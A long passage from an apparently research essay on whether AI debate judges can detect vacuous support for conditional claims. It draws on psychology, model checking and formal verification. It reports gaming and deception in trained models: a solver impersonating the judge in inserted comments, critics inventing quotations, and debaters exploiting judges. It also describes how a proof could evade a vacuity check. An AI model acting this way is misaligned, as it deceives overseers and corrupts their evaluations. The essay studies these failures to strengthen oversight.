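Bourlier, Jacquet and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence, not conditional meaning, accounts for the relevance effect*, defend the second account. They joined each of eight pairs of clauses with "if", with "and", or by placing one after the other as separate sentences. Fifty French speakers then chose the paraphrase that best fitted each text. One paraphrase used "as a result", which expresses a link, and the other used "despite this", which expresses that an expected link failed. Participants could also reject both.

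When the first clause described a cause of the second, people chose "as a result" 87 times out of 100 with "if", 87 with "and" and 82 with two separate sentences. The wording mattered more when the second clause explained the first, as in "The vase is broken. Someone dropped it." The counts were then 79, 43 and 57 respectively. Bourlier and colleagues attribute the low figure for "and" to a known linguistic restriction on how "and" joins clauses. They conclude that the link comes mainly from the reader's search for coherence. However, every pair in the experiment had some intelligible connection, so the results don't show how reliably people reject a conditional that lacks one.

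The dispute matters for AI debate because readers who look for coherence may supply a link that the debater never gave. Bourlier and colleagues quote the example "John took the train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there." Readers assume that the family is the reason for the trip, although the text doesn't say so. A judge who reads about a test suite and then about a safe patch might likewise assume that the tests showed the patch was safe.

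Some defenders of the coherence account have suggested that a shared topic is enough to make a conditional acceptable, and their opponents have published experiments meant to show that it isn't. A vacuous argument in a debate would nearly always share a topic with the claim. The dead server log, for example, is about the tests that the claim mentions. Sophia's shoes are much easier to recognise as irrelevant, so the drop from 97 to 46 may overstate how well judges would notice a missing link that a debater wanted to hide.

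### How language models rate conditionals

Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, gave the 144 conditionals from the 2016 experiment to four language models, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). They had the models rate the conditional probability, the probability of the whole conditional and its acceptability, then compared the ratings with the human data.

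On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, people gave an average rating of 0.19 to conditionals whose antecedent supported the consequent and −0.25 to unrelated ones. The models also rated unrelated conditionals negatively, with averages between −0.37 and −0.20. Without examples in the prompt, only the larger Qwen model came close to the human average for supported conditionals, with 0.16. The other three gave them nearly neutral average ratings, between 0.01 and 0.06. An AI judge with this tendency might reject vacuous support but also give too little credit to real support.

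Larger models weren't reliably better at distinguishing supporting conditionals from unrelated ones. After Orth and colleagues controlled for conditional probability, the larger Llama model rated supporting conditionals only 0.01 higher than unrelated ones, while the smaller one rated them 0.30 higher. Adding three worked examples to the larger model's prompt raised its difference to 0.19. A designer who wants a judge to take relevance into account would therefore have to test the exact model and prompt. All four models date from 2024, and current judges may do better.

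A newer comparison, *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), includes GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but measures something slightly different. It gave 120 people and four models sentences such as "If Daniel drinks tea, he will make tea for his sister" and asked how likely it was that Daniel had a sister, which the sentence takes for granted. The antecedents varied in how relevant they were to the assumed fact. In this example, drinking tea has nothing to do with having a sister.

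Azin and colleagues also had another model grade the reasoning behind each answer against a checklist of more than 50 questions. The models whose ratings best matched the human ones often reasoned incoherently, while models that reasoned better gave less human-like ratings. Two linguistics students who checked a sample of the grading agreed with it only 79 per cent of the time. Still, a judge model may rate a set of test conditionals sensibly without tracking the link at all, and may fail when a debater words an argument in an unfamiliar way.

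### Relevance in whole debates

de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, compared how well language models debate with how well they analyse debates. They collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. In most, the models followed a formal set of dialogue rules about when to assert, question, challenge or withdraw a claim. The models argued persuasively. Of the people who debated a model with these rules, 11 per cent said they had changed their minds, compared with 3 per cent of those who debated ordinary ChatGPT.

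Five professional annotators then marked the arguments in each transcript, including whether the reasons were relevant to the thesis, and four other models did the same. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators agreed with one another at 0.86 on average. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, which de Wynter and Yuan describe as close to chance overall.

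The models did relatively well at judging whether reasons were relevant. GPT-4o reached 0.6 on this question, the highest figure for any model on any question. The models were worse at noticing that a debater had given reasons at all, and often answered "no reasons provided" where people saw some. Their verdicts also often conflicted with their own ratings. On average, they chose the debater with the higher total for argument strength as the winner 55 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the human annotators. A model judging an AI debate could therefore mark a reason as irrelevant and still award the win to the debater who gave it.

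### Debate against direct judge reward

An untrained debater may make a vacuous argument by accident, but training rewards any argument the judge accepts. Researchers call it judge hacking when an AI system raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of giving better answers.

Kenton and colleagues trained a solver, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67 per cent of the problems on its own. When the solver trained with the judge alone, its accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. It learned to insert comments in which it pretended to be the judge or a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60 per cent almost all did. The solver also used an authoritative tone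 or declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic limited to short replies, the solver stopped impersonating the judge, and its accuracy held up after peaking. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, and the judge found this convincing. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority. This is the most encouraging result for the view that judges can recognise a pointless objection, although the judge only had to decide whether a final answer was right.

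When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the critic began making up quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. The judge was easily swayed. When the solver could rebut the critic, the weakened judge supported almost the same accuracy as the normal judge did without a rebuttal. In a debate about a conditional, a right of reply might similarly protect a proponent with a real link against a false charge of irrelevance.

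Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic on fixed solutions using an answer key. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when this was its only task. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. An honest opponent could likewise recognize vacuous support but fail to convince the judge that the link is missing.

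In a plain-language account of the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They say the critic may lie without the protocol having failed, because users see only the solver's first answer. That is reasonable for mathematics, but less so if an overseer reads the debate to learn whether p has any bearing on q. They also expect strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, to find flaws in the judge unless something in the training process prevents this.

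A critic can become the main source of judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent experiments with a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious criticisms. They think the difference arose partly because the model could solve most of those problems before training.

### Choosing the argument the judge likes best

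Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated them in 2026 with a method called best-of-N. A model writes N answers, and the experimenters keep the one the judge scores highest. A larger N puts more pressure on the judge, much as longer training would. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a Qwen model that answered with a single word. The 28 questions came from programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs.

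On the programming questions, choosing the answers the judge liked best made the proposer win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further. A reply also helped on the grid puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Selecting the critic's most persuasive attacks did not significantly change the proposer's accuracy in any of the three areas. An ordinary critic was enough on most of these questions, though Arcadia Alignment notes that harder questions or stronger pressure on the proposer might change that.

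On the programming questions where better attacks did help, the critic had usually worked out a numerical counterexample. One question was to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A proposed solution used a formula that gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours. One critic also calculated 6 for this case, and the judge then gave the solution a 59 per cent chance of being right. Another critic calculated 4 and declared the formula refuted, which brought the judge's estimate down to 0.

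Both critics had made a mistake. The first move always reaches one neighbour, and reaching the other takes 4 more moves on average, so the right answer is 5. The judge was right to reject the formula, but the calculation that persuaded the judge was also wrong. The judge seems to have responded to a definite number and a confident conclusion. A vacuous argument can offer both, and unlike this critic's calculation, it can consist entirely of true statements.

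### Judges who follow the critic

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined the judge's verdicts without training any models. One model proposed an answer to a programming, mathematics or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker judge from the same model family then decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer.

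Debate helped in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. The judge's accuracy on logic puzzles rose by about 11 percentage points for both the Gemini pair and the Claude Opus pair. With the larger Qwen models, it rose by 7.6 points on programming and 2.5 on mathematics, and with the gpt-oss models it rose by 5 on mathematics. The Opus judge had accepted every answer when it heard only from the proposer. The plain accuracy figures show the same five improvements as Elasky and colleagues' preferred score, which a reader objected could favour debate for technical reasons.

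However, the judges relied heavily on the critic. The table gives their recall, which is roughly how often they reached the right verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Recall when the critic was right | Recall when the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 88% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 78% | 52% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably just accepting what the critic said, although the prompt had told them to check the solution themselves. Critics also tend to be wrong about harder questions, which may explain some of the gap. The weakest judges often summarised the arguments instead of checking them, and made simple arithmetic mistakes when they did check.

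If judges also side with opponents in disputes about relevance, the irrelevance attack in the earlier model of zero-sum incentives would often succeed against both vacuous and genuine claims. Proponents would then have little reason to prefer genuine claims.

Guan and Hou trained models through prover-estimator debate with rewards designed to match the theory, but the models did not learn to reason truthfully. On reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers, the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information. They conclude that training may never reach the honest strategy, even where theory predicts that it is the best one. A rule that in theory removes the incentive to make vacuous claims could fail for the same reason.

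### How far the findings carry over to vacuous support

None of the 2026 debate experiments varied whether the claim was conditional or scored whether a debater's support was vacuous. They show how easily debaters can mislead a judge about answers that can be checked with an answer key, tests or a proof checker, but not how often a vacuous argument would succeed.

Vacuous support may be harder to catch than the tricks in these experiments. A judge can expose a made-up quotation by rereading the solution, and a false calculation by repeating it. But the dead server log is genuine, so checking it carefully could even make the vacuous argument look stronger.

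The opponent also loses its strongest evidence, the counterexample. On programming questions, a critic can show the judge an input on which the program fails. A counterexample to "if the suite passes, the patch is safe" would be a situation in which this suite passes and this patch is unsafe, and neither version of the test-suite example provides one. The opponent has to discuss other patches or a repaired test suite and persuade the judge that these matter. An improvement that depended on counterexamples may therefore not appear in debates about vacuous claims.

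The psychological results are closer to the subject but come from easier conditions. Participants knew enough about presents and shoes to see at once whether one had anything to do with the other. A judge in AI debate may not know which part of a program a test covers, and faces a debater trying to make the test sound relevant. On the other hand, the participants had no opponent to point out a missing link. Carro and colleagues' results with human judges give some reason to hope that an opponent would help people.

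### An experiment that would test the matter directly

An experimenter could build small programs, patches and test suites, and have judges read short debates about the claim "If the test suite passes, the patch is safe". The claim would be true as a material conditional in every version, and only the support for it would differ.

| Version | Facts | Support the proponent gives |
|---|---|---|
| Linked | The tests cover the security code. The patch passes and is safe. | a description of what the tests check, and the record of earlier patches |
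| Idle antecedent | The tests check only page layout. The patch corrects a comment and passes. | the patch can't change what the program does |
| False antecedent, safe patch | A dead server makes the suite fail. The patch is safe. | the log of failures |
| False antecedent, unsafe patch | A dead server makes the suite fail. The patch has a security hole. | the same log |

The two dead server versions would show whether judges react to the missing link or just to an unsafe patch. All the proponent's statements should be true and of similar length, so that judges can't find the vacuous arguments by looking for false statements or short answers.

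The opponent would say nothing in a third of the debates, make an ordinary factual objection in another third, and call the support irrelevant in the rest. The charge of irrelevance would be unfair against the linked version, and including these unfair cases is essential because without them a judge could get a perfect score by upholding every such charge. The results would supply the success rates that had to be assumed in the model of zero-sum incentives.

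Each judge would answer one of three questions: whether the claim is true, which debater won, or whether to accept the next patch if it passes. Skovgaard Olsen's results suggest that people would distinguish the versions least well when asked about truth. If so, a designer could improve debate just by changing the question judges are asked.

The experimenter can also check the answer to the question about the next patch. After the debate, the experimenter would repair the dead server and run each suite on a few hundred new patches, half of them safe. *Causal Conditionals, Tendency Causal Claims and Statistical Relevance* describes a theory on which "if p, then q" is acceptable only if P(q\|p) is high and p raises the probability of q. If 95 per cent of the patches that pass the linked suite are safe, the rule meets both conditions. If only 50 per cent of those that pass the page-layout suite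 are safe, a pass gives the overseer no evidence about safety. *Williamson on indicatives and suppositional heuristics* calls relevance one of the most elusive concepts in this area and lists several rival definitions. Scoring judges by how well they handle new patches avoids having to choose one of the more contested definitions.

The experiment needn't be large. Suppose judges accept 80 per cent of linked claims and 65 per cent of vacuous ones. An experimenter would need about 135 independent verdicts in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Four versions and three kinds of opponent make twelve conditions, or about 1,600 verdicts for each question. The judges should include both people and several AI models. The experimenter could also repeat the test with the 144 everyday conditionals from 2016, which already have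 human ratings, to see whether the results depend on knowledge of software.

A second stage would add optimisation pressure. For each claim, a model would write 50 arguments, and people who didn't know the judge's scores would label each one as linked or vacuous. The experimenter would then compare the share of vacuous arguments in the whole set with their share among those the judge scores highest out of ten. If the second share is larger, training against that judge would probably encourage vacuous arguments. Arcadia Alignment's full method, with critiques and replies, took about 52,500 model calls per question, but a version with 50 critiques per argument and no replies would need 2,550.

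If this showed a problem, the experimenter could train debaters under each of the four rules and track the same share over time. Linked arguments should be available for some of the claims in this stage but not for others, since a debater with no good argument still has to say something. The experimenter should also record how often linked arguments lose, because a rule could halve the number of vacuous wins by making the judge suspicious of every conditional, which would also lead the judge to reject sound arguments.

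## Whether vacuous success can be detected by machine

An extra attack would be harder to misuse if a calculation could settle it. Engineers who verify computer chips have used such calculations since the 1990s, because a chip design can satisfy a conditional requirement vacuously, much as a debater can vacuously win a conditional claim. Researchers who use AI to write formal mathematics and verified software have since run into the same problem. Nobody seems to have tried these checks in AI debate.

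### A request that never comes

A model checker is a program that takes a model of a system, usually with finitely many states, and checks whether every possible run satisfies a requirement. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi, in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, use the requirement "every request is eventually followed by a grant". It might apply to an arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared memory. In temporal logic, the requirement is AG(req → AF grant), where AG means "at every point of every run" and AF means "sooner or later, however the run continues".

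If the requirement fails, the model checker produces a run in which a request goes unanswered, and the engineers can study it. They get no such run when the requirement passes, which also happens if no request ever occurs, perhaps because someone left the request wire unconnected in the model. The engineers may then think they have verified the arbiter, although the check never covered how it responds to a request.

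In 1997, Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh of IBM published a method for catching such passes. They reported that, in their experience, typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's surroundings. The figure isn't a controlled count, and it comes from engineers who wanted to find their own mistakes, whereas a debater may gain from hiding theirs.

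### Replacing part of the requirement

Vacuity detection tests whether each part of a requirement affects the result.

1. Check the original requirement. Continue only if it passes.
2. Replace one part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the requirement harder to satisfy.
3. Check the new requirement on the same model.
4. If it passes too, flag the original pass as vacuous. If it fails, keep the run that the checker produces as a counterexample.

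Replacing a conditional's consequent with "false" or its antecedent with "true" makes it harder to satisfy, so one replacement is enough to test each part. For example, if the requirement that every request be followed by a grant passes with "false" in place of the grant, it would pass with any other statement there.

Replacing the grant with "false" turns the arbiter's requirement into "no request ever occurs", because "false" can never hold after a request. If the request is replaced with "true" instead, the requirement becomes "at every point, a grant eventually follows", whether or not anyone has requested one. Three hypothetical arbiters give different results.

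| Arbiter | Original requirement | "No request ever occurs" | "A grant always lies ahead" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its request wire is unconnected, and it never grants access. | passes | **passes** | fails | vacuous |
| It grants access every second cycle, whether or not anyone asks. | passes | fails | **passes** | vacuous |
| It grants access two cycles after each request and at no other time. | passes | fails | fails | not vacuous |

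The first arbiter resembles the dead server example, and the second resembles the spelling correction.

The failed checks are also useful. To refute "no request ever occurs" for the third arbiter, the model checker has to find a run with a request, say in cycle 3. The original requirement holds on every run, so this run must also contain a later grant, say in cycle 5. Beer and colleagues called such a run an interesting witness, and engineers can inspect it to see how the arbiter grants a request.

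Checking each replacement takes roughly as much computation as the original check. *LASA* (2025), which applies vacuity checking to hardware properties written by language models, cites a theorem that the total computation is at most about that of one check multiplied by the length of the formula. The arbiter's requirement needs two extra checks. Some tools avoid even these by inspecting the proof from the original successful check for variables it didn't need. Richer specification languages require more computation, and adding regular expressions can make the amount grow exponentially.

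### Definitions of "makes a difference"

Beer and colleagues' efficient algorithm covered only a restricted class of requirements. Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea to more expressive languages and examined formulas in finer detail. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi say that Kupferman and Vardi did not address whether this closer examination was practical or useful. The closer examination also raised the question of what it means for part of a formula to make no difference.

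Suppose a design in which the light is sometimes on and sometimes off must satisfy the requirement "whenever the light is on, the light is on". Replacing the first "the light is on" with "true" gives "the light is always on", which fails. Replacing the second with "false" gives "the light is never on", which also fails. A checker that replaces one occurrence at a time therefore reports a genuine pass. But if the same statement replaces both occurrences, the requirement passes whatever the statement is, so the light makes no difference and the pass is vacuous. This second answer seems right, but it can take much more computation to find. *LASA* reports that when a part occurs more than once, the problem is co-NP-complete for CTL, a common language for such requirements, which suggests that no efficient method handles every case. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) shows that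 the problem is no harder than model checking itself if changing the part from false to true can never make the formula false, or can never make it true.

Definitions also differ on what may replace a part of a requirement. A design with a single state never changes, so it satisfies "the light is always on or always off" whichever statement about the design replaces "the light is on". It would fail if the replacement could be an arbitrary signal that flickers independently of the design. Purandare and Somenzi describe a vacuous requirement more broadly, as one that could be made stronger without failing. The third arbiter also satisfies the stronger requirement "every request is followed by a grant within two cycles", so a designer would have to say which ways of strengthening count.

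Even with an agreed definition of vacuity, a checker can flag passes that nobody minds. Ben-David and Kupferman observe in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless. Suppose the requirement is "every request is followed by a grant or an error message", and the arbiter never produces an error. The requirement still passes when "false" replaces the error message, so the checker flags it, although the engineers are glad that there are no errors. In the IBM team's experience, vacuous passes always revealed a problem, but this may not hold for checks that examine every part of a formula.

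### Contradictory hypotheses in formal mathematics

Mathematicians and AI systems increasingly write theorems in Lean, a language whose central program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. A Lean theorem is usually a conditional whose antecedent is its hypotheses. If the hypotheses contradict one another, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an error in an early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The problem concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b with minimal period N. To express that N was minimal, the Lean version included the assumption that no number smaller than N was a period. But zero is smaller than N, and it counts as a period of every word in Lean because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. A model-generated proof derived a falsehood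 from this in a few lines and used it to "prove" the theorem without any combinatorics. The error can be fixed by assuming only that no positive number smaller than N is a period.

To catch such mistakes, Ammanamanchi and colleagues built a filter that ignores the conclusion and tries to prove a falsehood from the hypotheses, using simple automatic methods such as linear arithmetic. The filter succeeds easily when one hypothesis is x < 0 and another is x > 0. This test is the mathematical counterpart of replacing the grant with "false".

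Some contradictions are much harder to find. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, had AI agents translate a reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. One entry concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function of complex numbers, in the quadrant where the real and imaginary parts are both positive. The source lists these zeros in order of absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increased. Some of these zeros have arbitrarily small imaginary parts, and swapping the real and imaginary parts of any zero gives another zero. Some zeros therefore have arbitrarily small real parts, so no list of all the zeros can start with the one whose real part is smallest. The hypotheses were contradictory, yet the proof compiled and every language-model judge in the comparison accepted the translation.

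Mei and Douglas caught the error with a check that works only on a finished proof. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with an opaque statement, a new name with no properties Lean can use, and tries to compile the same proof again. An ordinary proof then fails because it leads to a different conclusion. A proof that still compiles would prove any conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory.

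### How often generated statements are vacuous

The highest recent figures come from AI-written software. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs written for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. However, 94.7 per cent of those had no postcondition, the clause that states what the output should be, and only 1.9 per cent had one that referred to a separately defined specification.

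Vempaty and colleagues warn that these figures measure the form of a program, not vacuity, since a postcondition can be useful without mentioning a separate specification or trivial despite mentioning one. They think so many postconditions may have been missing because the earlier system's prompt showed the model an example without one, but their comparisons don't rule out other causes. Most of the programs worked, with 92.6 per cent of all attempts passing the standard tests. As with the spelling correction, the conclusion that a program worked was usually true, but the verification gave little reason to believe it.

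They also tested their own system, which requires every verified component to refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. A specification can be too weak to exclude wrong answers. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

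Weak specifications may be a bigger problem than empty ones. *Re:Form* (2025), which trained models to write Dafny specifications, analysed 115 failures. Sixty were weaker than the reference specification, 51 could not be verified, and only 4 were trivial, such as a postcondition that reads "true".

The figures for formal mathematics vary widely. *Lean-GAP* (2026) counts several patterns that Lean accepts, including theorems whose conclusion is simply "True" and hypotheses replaced with "True". The number of theorems that concluded "True" ranged from 0 to 85 across five groups of results. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 398 machine-certified defects in about 10,300 problems from five benchmarks and their variants. That total includes false statements and unproved axioms as well as vacuous theorems, and it counts some problems more than once.

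Mei and Douglas's vacuity check flagged 39 statements in three existing datasets, and experts judged 21 of these flags to be false alarms. Two of the datasets had no proofs to recompile, so on those the check could only look for statements that a trivial proof method could settle. Mei and Douglas also combined the check with numerical tests and language-model judges on their own dataset. Of the statements that this combination accepted, 4.8 per cent were wrong, compared with 15.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 alone. But it also flagged 45.1 per cent of the correct statements, compared with 17.6 per cent for GPT-5.5 alone. An equally strict debate rule would make many sound arguments lose.

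### The checks as extra attacks

Each of these checks resembles an attack that an opponent might make in a debate.

| Machine check | Closest extra attack | What the machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the consequent with "false" and check again | possibility attack | a model of the system |
| Replace the antecedent with "true" and check again | difference attack | a model of the system |
| Try to prove a falsehood from the hypotheses | possibility attack | a formal statement |
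| Delete a hypothesis and recompile the proof | use attack | a formal proof |
| Replace the conclusion with an opaque statement and recompile the proof | none of the four exactly | a formal proof |

In a debate, the success of the possibility attack depends on how well the proponent describes a situation and how well the opponent looks for a flaw in it. A model checker searches every run of the model, so neither side can win through the other's lack of skill. However, whoever builds the model decides which facts to hold fixed. An engineer who models a server as switched off, with no way to turn it on, has already decided that it stays off. Debaters who disagreed about this would have to argue over the model before running the check.

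Unlike the possibility attack, the opaque-conclusion check (the last in the table) accepts good proofs by contradiction. A powerful enough filter for contradictory hypotheses would flag the earlier claim that begins "if √2 is a fraction". The usual proof of that claim would pass the opaque-conclusion check, because it leads to the stated conclusion and no other. The check tests how the proof reaches its conclusion, not whether the antecedent is possible.

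A determined debater could still evade the check. Suppose a proof derives the stated conclusion from contradictory hypotheses as an intermediate step, then repeats it as the last line. When the program replaces the theorem's conclusion with the opaque statement, the last line no longer matches and the proof fails to compile, so the program would treat a vacuous proof as genuine. Mei and Douglas acknowledge that subtly vacuous proofs may escape their check, and training debaters against it would reward them for finding such proofs.

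Deleting a hypothesis can cause the opposite error. One of Mei and Douglas's verified theorems states that Γ(s)Γ(1−s) = π/sin(πs) if s is not a whole number, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers. A mathematician needs the hypothesis because sin(πs) is zero at whole numbers, so the formula would divide by zero. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and both sides are zero at every whole number. The proof therefore works without the hypothesis, and a use attack settled by Lean would defeat a proponent who had stated the formula correctly.

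No filter can find every contradiction either. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is contradictory. A program that searches for a proof of a falsehood will eventually find one if it exists, but if none exists, the search may never end. In practice, a filter stops after trying a few methods, so a statement that passes may still be contradictory, as the Fresnel theorem was. Finite models avoid this problem because a program can examine every state, although a realistic design may have too many states to check in the time available.

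### Producing a case in ordinary language

Most debates have no model to check against. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* notes that it is unclear how to define vacuity for requirements when there is no system to satisfy them, and claims in ordinary language are even less precise. Debaters could translate a claim into Lean, but the CombiBench and Fresnel errors both arose in translation. A judge who can't follow the original argument may also be unable to tell whether the translation is faithful.

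Some claims, however, are about things that a machine can run. For the rule "if the test suite passes, the patch is safe", the debate could require the proponent to supply a safe patch that passes and let the opponent try to supply an unsafe one that also passes. A program would run the suite on both. With the dead server, the proponent loses because no patch passes. If the suite checks only page layout, the opponent can plant a security hole that doesn't affect the layout, and the patch will pass. The opponent has to choose the unsafe patch, because the proponent would choose one that also broke the layout and so failed the suite. Someone must still confirm that one patch is safe and the other is not, but this is easier when the opponent has planted the flaw and can point to it.

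Vempaty and colleagues describe a similar test for specifications, called Post2Exe. It turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on outputs known to be right or wrong. In the largest-number-in-a-list example, it would reject the weak specification for accepting 0.

When nothing can be run, the rules could still require the proponent to produce one recorded case in which p held. For "if the alarm sounds, someone will respond", that could be the log of a past alarm. The judge would have to decide whether the log was genuine and the circumstances similar, a narrower task than deciding what counts as support. One case doesn't show that the alarm caused the response, since someone might have been passing by when it sounded. The requirement would also be unfair to an honest proponent when p has never happened, as with a new model that has never had network access. The rules would then have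 to accept a simulated case or drop the requirement.

The opaque-conclusion check has a rough counterpart in ordinary language too. A judge can expose the dead server log by swapping the conclusion for its opposite, and the spelling correction by swapping the antecedent. A program could make both swaps, ask a judge who hasn't seen the debate to rate each version, and flag an argument that scores about as well after a swap. The judge could still make mistakes, but wouldn't have to recognise irrelevance, because the program would compare the scores. A debater could try to defeat the first swap by repeating the original conclusion throughout the argument, so the program would need to replace every occurrence.
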